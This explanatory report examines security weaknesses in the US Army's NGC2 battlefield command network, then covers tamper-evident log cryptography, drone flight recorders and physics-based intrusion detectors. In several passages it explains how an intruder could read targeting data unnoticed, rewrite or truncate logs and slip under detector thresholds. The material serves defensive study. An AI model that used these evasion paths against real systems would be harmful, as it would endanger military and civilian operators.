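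The Army's older command systems each handle one function, such as artillery, supplies or airspace. According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), NGC2 replaces them with a network that shares data across all functions. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) divides the network into four layers. The transport layer consists of radios and satellite links, and the infrastructure layer consists of servers and storage. The data layer gives every program the same information, and the application layer contains the programs soldiers use. AFCEA's *Army Establishes the Way Forward With NGC2 Ecosystem* (2026) counts 45 applications and more than 60 vendors.

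In simplified form, an artillery attack could pass through the network like this:

1. A drone crew or a soldier with a tablet reports the position of an enemy vehicle.
2. The data layer passes the report to the applications that planners and artillery officers use.
3. An officer checks that no friendly troops are nearby and approves the attack.
4. An application sends the coordinates to a howitzer crew, who aim and fire.

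NGC2 shows the crew where to aim. Someone who changed the coordinates at the second step could make an undamaged howitzer hit the wrong place, and someone who moved a friendly unit's symbol could mislead the officer at the third. NGC2 therefore counts as weapon control software, although it is not itself a weapon. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll described NGC2's advantage as the speed with which a force can "sense a target, process the data, and deliver a kinetic effect".

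Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* reports that the network also supports drone operations. An intruder in the network might send a drone crew to the wrong place without tampering with the drone or its ground control station. A growing number of devices feed the network. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* says that when somebody offers the Army a new sensor, the first question is now "does it talk to NGC2?"

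### The memo of 5 September 2025

Gabriele Chiulli, the chief technology officer, was also the official responsible for authorising the prototype. The news site Breaking Defense first reported Chiulli's internal memo, and Reuters then saw it too. The Reuters report, published as BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, lists three main faults:

- Any authorised user could open all applications and data, regardless of security clearance or task.
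- The system did not log what users did with this access.
- It ran other companies' applications that the Army had not assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others each had more than 200 flaws that still needed assessment.

The figure of 25 is more worrying than the larger ones, because programs that scan code often report flaws that turn out to be harmless, and nobody had yet checked which of the 200 were harmless.

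Chiulli warned that the Army had to treat the system as a very high risk because of the likelihood that an enemy would gain "persistent undetectable access". The three faults together explain this warning. An intruder who exploited a flaw in a weather application could act as the officer using it. Because every user can open everything, the intruder could then read target lists and troop positions. Without a log of users' actions, nobody could see that someone was using the weather officer's account to read them. The intruder could stay until someone replaced the application, and might then return through another one that nobody had assessed.

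Correcting any one of the faults would help. With proper access limits, the intruder would see little except weather information. With a log, a reviewer might notice the odd behaviour. If the applications were secure, the intruder would need a stolen account or a dishonest soldier's help.

Access limits matter more as the number of users grows. In an invented force of 1,000 users, each account has a 0.1 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance that an intruder gets at least one account is

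1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent.

If every account can open the target list, this is also the chance that the intruder can read it. If only ten can open it, the chance falls to 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1 per cent.

"Undetectable" may be slightly too strong, since monitoring of network traffic could still reveal a large transfer of data to an unknown address, though not which user had opened which file. Neither news organisation reported an intrusion, but the Army had no records of users' actions with which to rule one out.

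According to the memo quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, the faults came from "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight. Army leaders later told Axios that cybersecurity had shaped the platform from the beginning. The memo is better evidence about the early months because Chiulli wrote it for colleagues who had to decide what to do, whereas the leaders were speaking to reporters.

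### The replies

Anduril, a maker of drones and military software, led work on the prototype under a $100 million contract. It told Reuters that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already addressed the concerns as part of normal development. This is plausible, because the Army had awarded the contract only months earlier and Anduril said it had a prototype working in a battlefield test within eight weeks. But the memo was four weeks old when Reuters published its story, and Reuters reported no test results to support Anduril's statement.

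Palantir, a data analysis company and a partner in the project, replied that "No vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform." This does not contradict the memo, which criticised the combined system and the applications running on it. A platform with no vulnerabilities will still let every user read all the data on it if its owner sets the access rules that way.

Palantir's claim has some official support. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Palantir Federal Cloud Service Forward Secures DISA Authorization*, the company announced that the Defense Information Systems Agency had extended its existing security approval to servers outside the cloud, including those near the front. Intelligence Community News' *Palantir earns DISA authorization for PFCS Forward* explains that customers inherit the approval and can skip much of the assessment of their own installation. The approval is evidence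 that the platform meets the agency's requirements, but not that the Army set the access rules in NGC2 correctly. Wrong settings are the kind of fault that an assessment of the installation would be most likely to find.

The Army's most specific reply came from Leonel Garciga, then its chief information officer and Chiulli's superior. *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025), a later version of the Reuters story, reports that many problems had taken only days or weeks to fix and that Garciga thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. Garciga was in a position to know, but this does not establish that the network had begun to log its users' actions or limit their access.

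In GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*, Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, said that the Army's data was scattered across many places. He said the Army would bring it together, protect it and direct people to it. This wider plan would not by itself correct the memo's first fault, because the Army would still have to limit what each user could open. One method is attribute-based access control, in which software compares facts about the user, such as unit, clearance and current task, with labels on the data. A drone pilot might then see targets in one brigade's area but not the names of informants there.

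### The programme in 2026

Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding* reports that Congress's final defence bill for fiscal year 2026 held back half of the programme's funds until the Army explained its plans for buying, testing and fielding the network.

On 22 June the Army chose a common data layer for its two test divisions, which had been using competing prototypes. According to the U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026), Anduril is the lead company, with Palantir and Raft as partners. The decision could make logging easier, because software in a shared layer can check and record every request for data, whichever application it comes from, but a mistake in that layer would affect every unit. According to GAO, the Army's requirements for the layer include services that help manage security and access, but requiring these services does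 not show that they work.

In July about 10,000 soldiers tested the network at Fort Irwin, in the Mojave Desert. Officials told reporters there that every application now went through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before soldiers used it. Monitoring software had detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Axios does not report what they found.

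The code reviews directly address the memo's third fault, and the isolated application is the best public evidence that the Army can now detect some suspicious activity on the network. But monitoring applications is different from logging users' actions. If someone used a stolen account to read files through an uncompromised application, the application would behave normally.

The Army then began to expand the network. *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the corps was getting the transport and infrastructure layers first. I Corps, in Washington state, was to get all four layers, starting with software in October. That month the Army also awarded nine companies $93.6 million to build more applications (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*).

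Chiulli, by then acting chief information officer, announced a system called Project Gatekeeper, in which AI checks vendors' code in an isolated environment before it enters any Army network. Lawrence (2026), in *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*, quotes Chiulli on what happens without it: "I’m not sure how they’re getting the code over to us." The remark suggests that, a year after the memo, the Army as a whole still had trouble tracking how software reached it. Gatekeeper aims to approve code within minutes, which will be safe only if the AI rarely misses a serious flaw. The officials gave no figures for how often it does.

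### Has anyone outside the programme tested the logs?

Several organisations outside the programme have examined NGC2, but none of the publicly described results establish whether its logs would reveal an intruder. Army Cyber Command has come closest to doing so. Its head told Axios that the command had assessed cyber defences alongside the network's tests for a year and passed its findings to the developers, but did not disclose those findings. The command does not build NGC2, but it is part of the Army.

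The Army Test and Evaluation Command reported on an exercise in early 2026. According to GAO, the command judged that the exercise had validated key capabilities in all four layers, and it left a review of the system's vulnerabilities to future tests. At an exercise in May, troops had to work through cyber and electronic attacks based on real threats. The Army's announcement does not say how many of the attacks anyone noticed.

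More than 100 assessors recorded results at Fort Irwin, where simulation specialists filled the Army's NGC2 network with artificial messages to test how much traffic it could carry. Borgeson (2026), in *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits*, reports that the specialists hoped by the next experiment to have a better model of "non-kinetic effects", which include jamming and cyberattacks. Reservists also searched for intruders during the exercise, but Garcia (2026), in *304th Cyber Battalion supports cyber operations during Project Convergence Capstone 6*, describes them protecting the network that the organisers used to run the exercise.

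GAO is the most independent of these bodies, but its August report covers schedules and costs. GAO found that the Army had no detailed schedule for its tentative goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032. The Pentagon's test office, which is independent of the Army, lost much of its staff in 2025.

A fairly simple test would show convincingly how well the logging works. A red team would use an ordinary soldier's account to try to open files that the soldier does not need, read others and alter a few. Investigators who did not know what the team had done would then try to reconstruct its actions from the logs. The measure would be the share of actions that they identified correctly and linked to the right account.

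### What a usable record needs at the front line

Logging is harder in the field than in an office. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reports that equipment at Fort Irwin overheated and lost its connection fairly often. Soldiers also share devices, wear gloves and have little time.

A record of users' actions first has to identify each user. The US Department of Defense (DoD) *Enterprise ICAM Reference Design* lists attribution as one benefit of giving each person or device a single digital identity. But an undated procurement notice, BidNet Direct's *Sources Sought Notice for Identity, Credential, and Access Management*, describes soldiers in the field as still relying on coarse, manually set access rules.

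The tablets at Fort Irwin show why it is hard to record which user took each action. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division tested NGC2, told reporters that an earlier version made troops repeatedly enter long passwords in moving vehicles. Commanders had the vendors change this so that soldiers could log in once. The change was sensible, but if a sergeant logs in and later hands the tablet to a private, the log may record the private's actions as the sergeant's.

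A compromise is to ask for proof of identity only before important actions, such as approving an attack. If a password takes 20 seconds to enter and a soldier enters it 40 times a day, the soldier spends about 13 minutes a day on it. Tapping a personal token for two seconds before each of five important actions takes ten seconds in total. It would remain less certain who made the other entries, and the log should mark those entries as less certain.

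Investigators also need the tablets' clocks to agree. A cheap clock that drifts by 20 parts per million can be wrong by about five seconds after three days without correction, so two tablets drifting in opposite directions can differ by ten. If one tablet records a change to a target's coordinates at 14:03:06 and another records an officer's approval at 14:03:12, investigators cannot tell from these times whether the officer approved the old target or the new one. Devices often set their clocks by satellite navigation, which an enemy may jam or imitate, so each tablet should record when it last corrected its clock and by how much. Giving each version of a target a number, and logging that number with the approval, would show which version the officer approved even if the clocks disagreed.

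When a tablet loses its connection, it has to store its log entries and send them later. If it makes 2,000 entries a day of 500 bytes each, it will have three megabytes to send after three days. Over a poor link of 10 kilobits per second, this would take 40 minutes and delay urgent messages. The tablet could send the most important 5 per cent first, such as logins, changes to targets and approvals, in two minutes. If the entries were numbered consecutively, the receiver could tell how many were still missing. If the tablet burns or the enemy captures it before it reconnects, the unsent entries are lost unless a nearby vehicle has kept a copy.

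A disconnected tablet also cannot check with a server whether a user still has permission. It can store permissions that expire after, say, 24 hours, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen tablet. The same limit would lock out a platoon that had been out of contact for two days, so a commander might let permissions for maps last longer than those for target lists.

Finally, the people who use or run the system should not be able to edit its log. Federal News Network's *Army expands ICAM capabilities to the tactical edge* (2025), an article sponsored by the identity management company Okta, quotes an official who wanted to enforce this separation of duties in the Army's financial systems and to eliminate "orphaned accounts", whose owners have left. Both aims apply to a command network. A battalion's administrator needs wide powers to repair tablets, and a vendor's engineers may need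 the same powers to update an application. So that neither can erase the record, the tablets could send copies of log entries to a server run by another unit, where the battalion and the vendor can add entries but not change or remove them. That unit's own administrators could still alter the copies, so the server also needs cryptographic protection that would expose a change.

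## Logs that reveal alteration

Cryptographic protection of logs matters even more on a drone that has lost its link than on a command network's log server, because the drone cannot send copies of its entries anywhere. The aim is a tamper-evident log, meaning one that reveals changes even if the person who made them controlled the computer.

### Hash functions and message authentication codes

Hash functions, which also help to check software updates, are useful for logs because nobody can feasibly work out unknown data from its hash or find two different pieces of data with the same hash.

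In a hash chain, the hash for each entry also covers the hash before it:

h(n) = H(h(n−1), entry n).

In a hash-chained log of 1,000 entries, changing entry 200 changes every hash from 200 to 1,000. But anyone can compute a hash, so an intruder who rewrites entry 200 can recompute those 801 hashes and make the chain look correct again.

A message authentication code adds a secret key. The computer calculates a tag from the key and the message, and only someone with the key can calculate the right tag for a changed message. Checking a tag requires the same key, so anyone who can check a tag can also forge one. With a digital signature, people check the signature using a public key, which they can't use to forge one.

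A computer that tags its own log entries must hold the key used to make the tags. An intruder who takes over the computer can use that key to make valid tags for altered entries, including entries written before the takeover.

### Replacing the key after every entry

Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, solved the problem of old entries by making the computer forget its keys. They assumed a machine that somebody might eventually take over and a trusted computer that it could contact only now and then. For a drone, the trusted computer could be at its base. The two begin by agreeing on a secret starting key, A(1). For each entry n, the drone then does the following:

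1. It derives an encryption key from A(n) and the type of entry, and encrypts the entry.
2. It extends the hash chain: Y(n) = H(Y(n−1), encrypted entry n, type of entry).
3. It computes a tag for the new end of the chain: Z(n) = MAC(A(n), Y(n)).
4. It computes the next key, A(n+1) = H(A(n)), and erases both A(n) and the encryption key.

The hash function works in only one direction. An intruder who has A(500) can compute A(501) and every later key, but not A(499). The base kept A(1), so it can compute all the keys and check the whole log. Each chain value depends on all the entries before it, so one valid tag authenticates every entry up to that point.

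The encryption prevents an enemy who captures the drone from reading entries whose keys the drone has erased. The base can also give an accident investigator the keys for engine data alone, so the investigator can read those entries but cannot read the target list or alter anything.

Since the base can compute every key, it could forge the whole log. This hardly matters when an air force is checking its own aircraft. In a trial, though, a defendant would have to trust the police force that held A(1), so the police would do better to deposit signed summaries with someone else.

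### A break-in at entry 500

Suppose a drone's log has 1,000 entries and an intruder took over the flight computer at entry 500, which recorded an unknown program gaining administrator rights.

| Entries | What the intruder can do | What the base can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1–499 | Delete them, but not change them unnoticed | Any that pass the check are as the drone wrote them |
| 500 | Rewrite it only with the key A(500) | Depends on whether the drone erased that key in time |
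| 501–1,000 | Write anything, with valid tags | Nothing, even if every tag is correct |

If the drone wrote entry 500, computed A(501) and erased A(500) before the intruder could read its memory, the intruder is too late to change the record of the break-in. If the intruder read A(500) before the drone erased it, they can replace the entry with a harmless one, such as a routine battery reading, and give it a valid tag. The base would then find 1,000 valid entries and no sign of a break-in.

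Many logging programs put events in a queue and process them later, which gives an intruder time to alter them first. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments showing that an intruder can reach the queue in time. The paper's own system, Nitro, signs each event before the computer carries on, and Zhao and colleagues assume that this is fast enough to prevent undetected changes.

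The intruder can also delete entries. If entries 300 to 500 disappear from the middle, entry 501 no longer matches entry 299, and the base will notice. But if the intruder deletes everything from entry 300 onwards, the remaining 299 entries pass every check. Schneier and Kelsey's design ends each log with a closing record, which the intruder cannot forge at an earlier point because the key for that point is gone. A missing closing record therefore shows that the log did not end normally, though the drone may simply have crashed or run out of power.

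Nitro reduces this problem by keeping one running tag for the whole log instead of a readable tag for each entry. To pass off the first 299 entries as the complete log, the intruder would need the running tag's value at entry 299, which the computer has since overwritten. Nitro stores some earlier tags, but encrypts them. If a crash destroys the running tag, the examiner has only the last stored tag and cannot tell whether somebody removed the entries after it.

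### Checking one entry among a million

Checking a chain takes a lot of data, because an auditor who wants to compare one old entry with the latest hash needs all the hashes in between. In a log of 80 million entries, that could mean 800 megabytes, according to Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*. They arranged the hashes in a tree instead. With eight entries, it works like this:

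1. The computer hashes each entry, which gives h1 to h8.
2. It hashes these in pairs, so that h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4) and so on.
3. It hashes the pairs in pairs, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. It hashes those two together. The result, called the root, depends on all eight entries, and the computer signs it.

To check entry 3, an auditor needs the entry and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor computes h3 from the entry, then h34, h1234 and the root. If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log and nobody has changed it since the computer signed that root.

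Doubling the log adds only one hash to each proof. A full tree with 20 levels holds 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 entries, so a proof for any one of them needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Crosby and Wallach's proofs were about 3 kilobytes, partly because their log was 80 times larger and partly because their tree also stored information for searches.

### Why somebody outside must keep old roots

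Suppose a company stores a police force's drone records in such a tree, and on Monday one of its employees removes an embarrassing entry. The employee can rebuild the tree without that entry and sign the new root. Every remaining entry will pass the check against the new root. Only someone who has kept Sunday's root can discover the change, by demanding proof that the new tree contains everything in the old one. The company cannot produce this proof if the entry is missing. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs at most about 40 hashes.

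The company could also keep two versions of the log and show one to the police and the other to a defence lawyer. Each version would be consistent over time, so the two sides would find out only by comparing roots. Crosby and Wallach therefore want either the company to publish its roots where everyone sees the same ones, or the people who submit entries to pass the signed roots to auditors, who exchange them. They write that "tamper-evidence requires auditing", because a company can safely alter whatever a root covers if it knows nobody will check that root. A protected log is of little use if nobody examines it, as with the alarms that went unread in GAO's weapon tests.

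Schneier and Kelsey's method protects the entries a machine logged before an intruder took it over. Crosby and Wallach assume that the machine storing the log may be untrustworthy from the start, so their method suits a police force that depends on a vendor's cloud service. It still relies on each entry being truthful when the drone or officer submits it.

### What cryptography cannot add to a log

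A log cannot record an event that the system did not detect, so the Predators in Iraq had nothing to log when militants received their video. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a tamper-evident log for AI programs that carry out long tasks. Its goals expressly exclude completeness, so the log protects the events that reach it but does not guarantee that all events do.

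A protected log can also contain false entries. Even a perfect tamper-evident log on the helicopter in the 2012 Texas test would have preserved the false climb reported by its satellite receiver. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) makes the same point about ROS 2, a widely used set of software for robots. The security functions in ROS 2 stop outsiders from altering messages in transit, but do not verify that the data in them match the robot's physical state.

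Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful intruder might also add log entries for a fake attack hours after the real one. An investigator who believed the later time might restore the machine from a backup that already contained the intruder's software.

Finally, if a log has had no outside contact, the base may not be able to tell that its end is missing. If the base knows that the log once reached entry 450, it will reject one that stops at 299. Otherwise it has to rely on other evidence. When a drone lands after a two-hour flight with a 40-minute log, part of the log is obviously missing, but there may be no such clue if searchers find only a memory card in a field.

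### A drone with no link and little storage

Drones rarely have more than tens of gigabytes of internal storage, according to Mantas and Patsakis. This is enough for a protected flight log. A hypothetical drone that writes twenty 100-byte entries a second would produce 7.2 megabytes an hour. Adding a 32-byte hash and a 32-byte tag to each entry would increase this to 11.8 megabytes, so a 16-gigabyte card could hold the log of more than 1,300 hours of flight.

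Video, however, fills the same card in less than four and a half hours at one megabyte a second, and the drone then has to overwrite old recordings. The drone can keep a 32-byte hash of each second of video in the flight log, which takes almost no space. After the video is overwritten, the hashes can still show whether a copy that the drone transmitted earlier is genuine.

If the flight log becomes too large, Crosby and Wallach's tree allows the computer to delete unimportant entries and prove that it deleted no others. Whoever submits an entry can mark it as important, and the tree carries the mark up to the root. In one test with records from 13 servers, Crosby and Wallach kept only one server's entries, which made up 1.9 per cent of the total, and the log shrank to 2.3 per cent of its former size. A drone could use the method to keep arming commands and changes of target for months while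 discarding routine battery readings. Before the drone deletes any part of the log, auditors have to complete the checks that need it.

Schneier and Kelsey, like Zhao and colleagues, assume that overwriting a key destroys it. But a memory card often writes the new value in a different place and leaves the old one readable for a while. The drone should therefore keep the key only in working memory, where it is lost if the power fails. After a restart, the drone has to begin a new log with a new starting key. It can store this key in the first entry, encrypted so that only the base can read it. Until the base receives word of the new log, an intruder can delete that entire log without leaving a gap.

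An enemy who captures a drone in flight or soon after landing also gets its current key and can add invented entries to the end of the log. If Iran had captured such a log with the RQ-170, it could have published a version with a false ending. The United States could have shown that the earlier part was genuine, but only to people who trusted it with the starting key. For the owner, losing the log is usually worse, because the owner can no longer use it to find out what happened.

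### Three ways to keep a record out of reach

Cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot stop one, as Schneier and Kelsey point out. To stop deletion, they suggest storage that only allows data to be added, such as a recordable disc or a paper printout. Crosby and Wallach's tree works well with such storage because each part stops changing once it is full, so the computer can write the parts in order and never rewrite them. But a drone that uses such storage cannot free space by deleting old entries.

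A separate recorder chip keeps the log away from an intruder in the flight computer. Zhao and colleagues describe two research systems of this kind for ordinary computers, HardLog and OmniLog, which send events to a small extra circuit board as they happen. The main computer must wait until the board has stored each event, which slows it down under heavy load. Other systems, such as SGX-Log and Custos, use a protected area inside an Intel processor. They don't need the extra board, but they require particular processors.

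The third method is to send short summaries to the base. A summary for the invented drone could contain the latest chain value, its tag and the number of entries so far, which together take 68 bytes. Sending this over a poor link of 10 kilobits per second takes about 54 milliseconds, so a drone that sends one every ten seconds uses about half a per cent of the link's capacity.

| Method | What it protects | What defeats it |
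|---|---|---|
| Write-once storage | Existing entries against deletion by software | A full card, fire, or a captor who keeps or destroys it |
| Separate recorder chip | The log against an intruder in the flight computer | False data from that computer, or capture of the drone |
| Periodic summaries | Everything up to the last summary against unnoticed change or cutting | A lost link, or loss of the log itself |

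Suppose the drone loses its link at 14:20 and the enemy captures it at 14:50. The base has no summary of the 36,000 entries the drone wrote in between. The base can use the summaries from before 14:20 only to check a recovered log, because nobody can reconstruct an entry from a hash. If an attack drone will not return, its owner should therefore have it transmit the most important entries in addition to the summaries, even though the signal may reveal its position.

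Drones flying together can partly make up for a lost link to the base. Schneier and Kelsey describe how machines can record each other's latest chain values in their own logs. If one of two drones comes down and the other returns, the returning drone's log will contain a recent summary of the lost drone's log. An intruder who wanted to rewrite the lost drone's log would have to alter the log of the one that returned as well.

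Schneier and Kelsey relate the interval between contacts to how often the owner expects a break-in. A police drone that lands after 25 minutes can transfer its log after each flight, but a reconnaissance aircraft on a 19-hour flight needs to send summaries on the way.

### Flight recorders for drones and robots

Large aircraft began to carry flight data recorders in 1958, and modern ones store more than 1,000 kinds of measurement. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says people trust these recorders because somebody other than the airline builds and seals them, and an independent investigator controls how they are opened and read. It compares a log written by the operator's own software to a logbook kept by the crew, which may be honest and carefully protected but still depends on the crew's word.

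Most drones have no independent flight recorder, because their own flight computer writes the log. According to *A Survey on Security and Privacy Issues of UAVs* (2021), important flight data may exist only in working memory, where they are hard to recover. Robots that take instructions in ordinary language have a similar problem. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) analyses the design of one such robot and finds no signed, protected logs in the parts that handle commands, plans and sensor data. After an accident, investigators would be unable to establish whether an operator's instruction, the language model's plan or a manipulated sensor had caused the movement.

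In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor readings and the machine's internal state. They called it "ethical" because they considered it irresponsible to use a robot without one.

*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through a fictional case in which an elderly woman falls in her kitchen and her care robot does not call for help. The robot never detected the fall, so its recorder has no entry for it. The recorder does show that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's sensors, that its own sensors were producing errors, and that it had asked aloud for help with the connection. From these records and witness statements, the investigators conclude that the robot did not cause the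 fall and that repeated cleaning with disinfectant had probably damaged its sensors. The evidence is invented, so the case does not prove that a real recorder would be as informative, but it illustrates how investigators can use a record to work out why the central event is missing from it.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) later set out a draft standard for a robot's data recorder. It allows data to flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot disturb the robot. Each record has a date and time. The recorder can store the position the software ordered for each motor, the position the motor reached, and each decision with the reason for it. On a drone, such a record would help distinguish a false command from a mechanical fault. When the storage is full, new records replace the oldest.

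The draft would need several changes before it could help against intruders:

- It protects each record with a checksum that needs no key. This reveals accidental damage, but an intruder who alters a record can simply compute a new checksum.
- It allows the recorder to be a program on the robot's own control computer. An intruder who takes over that computer may then control the recorder too.
- It suggests storing motor and sensor data every two seconds, which is reasonable for a slow indoor robot. The MQ-9 that crashed in August 2023 stalled four seconds after control passed to the pilot's console, so the recorder would have made about two records in that time.

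An intruder can also exploit the way recorders overwrite old data. Aircraft recorders keep 17 to 25 hours of data, but some car recorders keep only 30 seconds. If a drone's recorder holds two hours, an intruder can change the software and wait for three hours of ordinary flying to overwrite the evidence. Marking software changes and logins as records that the machine must not overwrite would prevent this, and would take little storage because such events are rare.

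### What secure logging costs

Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype nearly doubled the storage needed, because its tree took 13.6 gigabytes for a 14-gigabyte log. It added 1,750 entries a second on one processor core and spent 83 per cent of the time on signatures. That speed would have been ample for the invented drone's 20 entries a second, but modern systems that record every important request a program makes to the operating system can produce many thousands a second.

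Zhao and colleagues tested logging systems under such a load on a server with 36 logical processor cores. QuickLog2, the best earlier system of its type, increased processor time by 16 to 895 per cent. In stress tests it lost 31 to 98 per cent of the log data, and the computers running it often crashed. Nitro lost 0 to 2.2 per cent in the same tests. It loses less data partly because it gives each core its own key, so that the cores do not wait for each other, and because it shortens entries. In one test its average entry took 24 bytes, compared with 850 in the standard Linux log.

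The losses are a security problem because an examiner may not notice them. If the computer drops an event before signing it, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. An owner who installs a secure log and loses nine-tenths of the entries may be worse off than with an ordinary log. On a drone, a logging program that crashes the flight computer could bring down the aircraft, which is a strong argument for a separate recorder. Nitro's results may not apply to a small flight computer, since the test machine had 300 gigabytes of memory.

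A version called Nitro-R saves more processor time by discarding repeated events before signing them. Zhao and colleagues recommend the full version for government facilities and critical infrastructure because Nitro-R's shortened log may record the timing of events less precisely.

The log by Bindschaedler and colleagues takes a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes for each event. At 20 events a second, that is about one millisecond of processing per second on their test computer, and 37 megabytes an hour. In tests with artificial data, it detected every edit, deletion, reordering and split into two versions, with no false alarms. It groups events and publishes a 32-byte summary of each group on a public blockchain, a shared record that no single organisation can rewrite. With 100 events in a group, publication cost $2.30 for 100,000 events, or about a quarter of a cent for each summary.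 At one summary every ten seconds, publication would cost 83 cents an hour for each drone.

A blockchain makes sense if the parties to a dispute have no third party they both trust. A police force and a vendor could more simply agree on a timestamping service or a court's server, and Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that this may be cheaper. The timing of public summaries could also reveal when an armed force is flying a drone.

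None of these systems protects entries written after a break-in, and all of them need a secret that an intruder might steal from memory beforehand. KennyLoggings, an earlier system, prepares its keys in advance and keeps 3.2 megabytes of them in memory, while Nitro needs about 1.2 kilobytes on the test server. A smaller secret is harder to steal but must still be kept somewhere on the machine. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that software alone cannot stop an intruder from wiping the disk. An examiner would then know the log was gone but would need a copy kept elsewhere to learn what it had contained.

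## Detecting an intrusion from how the machine moves

A tamper-evident log can perfectly preserve a false position report. To recognise the report as false, the owner needs to compare it with something else, such as the movement predicted by the laws of motion. If a drone's motors have pushed it north for ten seconds but its satellite receiver shows that it has moved west, something is wrong, even if every login and command in the log looks normal.

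### From a prediction to an alarm

The detector needs a model of the machine, meaning equations that predict what each sensor should report next. Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), in *SAVIOR*, a paper on protecting drones and self-driving cars, give a simple example. For a vehicle with position p, speed v and acceleration a, and one reading every 0.1 seconds,

p(k+1) = p(k) + 0.1 × v(k)

v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.1 × a(k).

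A drone flying at 10 metres per second should be one metre further along at the next reading, a tenth of a second later. The residual r(k) is the difference between the sensor's reading and the model's prediction. If the receiver's reading puts the drone 2.5 metres further along, the residual is 1.5 metres.

Residuals are rarely exactly zero, because sensors are noisy and no model is perfect. A detector could raise an alarm whenever a single residual exceeds a limit. With a low limit, one noisy reading would set it off. With a high limit, it would miss a moderate error that lasted for minutes. The cumulative-sum test instead keeps a running score:

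S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b), with an alarm when S(k) > τ.

The score starts at zero. At each step the detector adds the size of the residual and subtracts an allowance, b, for ordinary errors. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long flight with small residuals does not delay a later alarm.

Suppose b is 0.5 metres and τ is 5 metres. A steady residual of 1.5 metres adds 1 metre to the score at each step. The score is 5 after five steps and 6 after the sixth, which raises the alarm. At ten readings a second, this takes 0.6 seconds. A steady residual of 0.4 metres is smaller than the allowance, so the score stays at zero and the alarm never sounds. A single bad reading of 4 metres raises the score to 3.5. If the residuals then return to 0.2 metres, the score is back at zero 12 steps later.

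A lower b catches smaller errors, as the table shows for τ = 5 metres.

| Steady residual | Alarm with b = 0.5 m | Alarm with b = 0.3 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m | Never | Step 51 |
| 0.45 m | Never | Step 34 |
| 0.6 m | Step 51 | Step 17 |
| 1.5 m | Step 6 | Step 5 |
| 6 m | Step 1 | Step 1 |

Lowering b causes more false alarms. Suppose gusts of wind push an uncompromised drone for a minute, producing residuals of about 0.45 metres. With b at 0.5, the detector raises no alarm. With b at 0.3, it raises a false alarm after 3.4 seconds, and if the score restarts at zero after each alarm, it raises 17 in the minute. Raising τ from 5 to 20 metres only delays the first alarm to 13.4 seconds. In a windy place, the owner has to choose a larger b and accept that some real intrusions will go unnoticed.

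Quinonez and colleagues observed this problem in simulated gusts. The drone's control software worked against the wind, and the detector raised false alarms because its model did not include wind. Adding readings from a wind sensor to the model helped avoid these false alarms. The team could not test this on its real drone because there was no significant wind during the flights.

### Control invariants and SAVIOR

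An invariant is a relationship that should always hold while a system works normally. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review of detection methods, rates invariants as particularly effective against attacks that manipulate several parts of a system at once. To escape detection, the false values would have to be consistent with each other and with the machine's movement.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, applied the idea to drones and ground robots. Their "control invariants" describe how one particular vehicle, with its own weight, shape and control software, responds to a target such as a new angle:

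next state = A × current state + B × target

predicted output = C × current state + D × target.

A, B, C and D are tables of numbers that the researchers fitted to data from test missions. For one drone, about five missions were enough. The detector added up the squared residuals over a window of 0.5 to 4.7 seconds, depending on the vehicle. If the average squared residual stayed below a threshold, the detector reset the sum to zero.

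The team tested ten vehicles, four real and six simulated, and ran one of the real drones with two different control programs. It added code to the control programs to imitate three kinds of attack: false sensor readings, false signals to the motors, and altered control settings. The detector caught every attack, on average within 0.2 seconds. It raised no false alarms in 20 normal missions per vehicle and slowed the control program by less than 2.3 per cent. In one case study, the detector took 1.1 seconds to catch an altered setting because the change took time to affect the drone's movement.

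These results are impressive, but 20 missions are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. A vehicle that raised a false alarm on 14 per cent of its missions would have a 5 per cent chance of completing 20 without one. Some of the attacks were also crude. In one, the team replaced the drone's true roll angle with random values, which are easy to notice.

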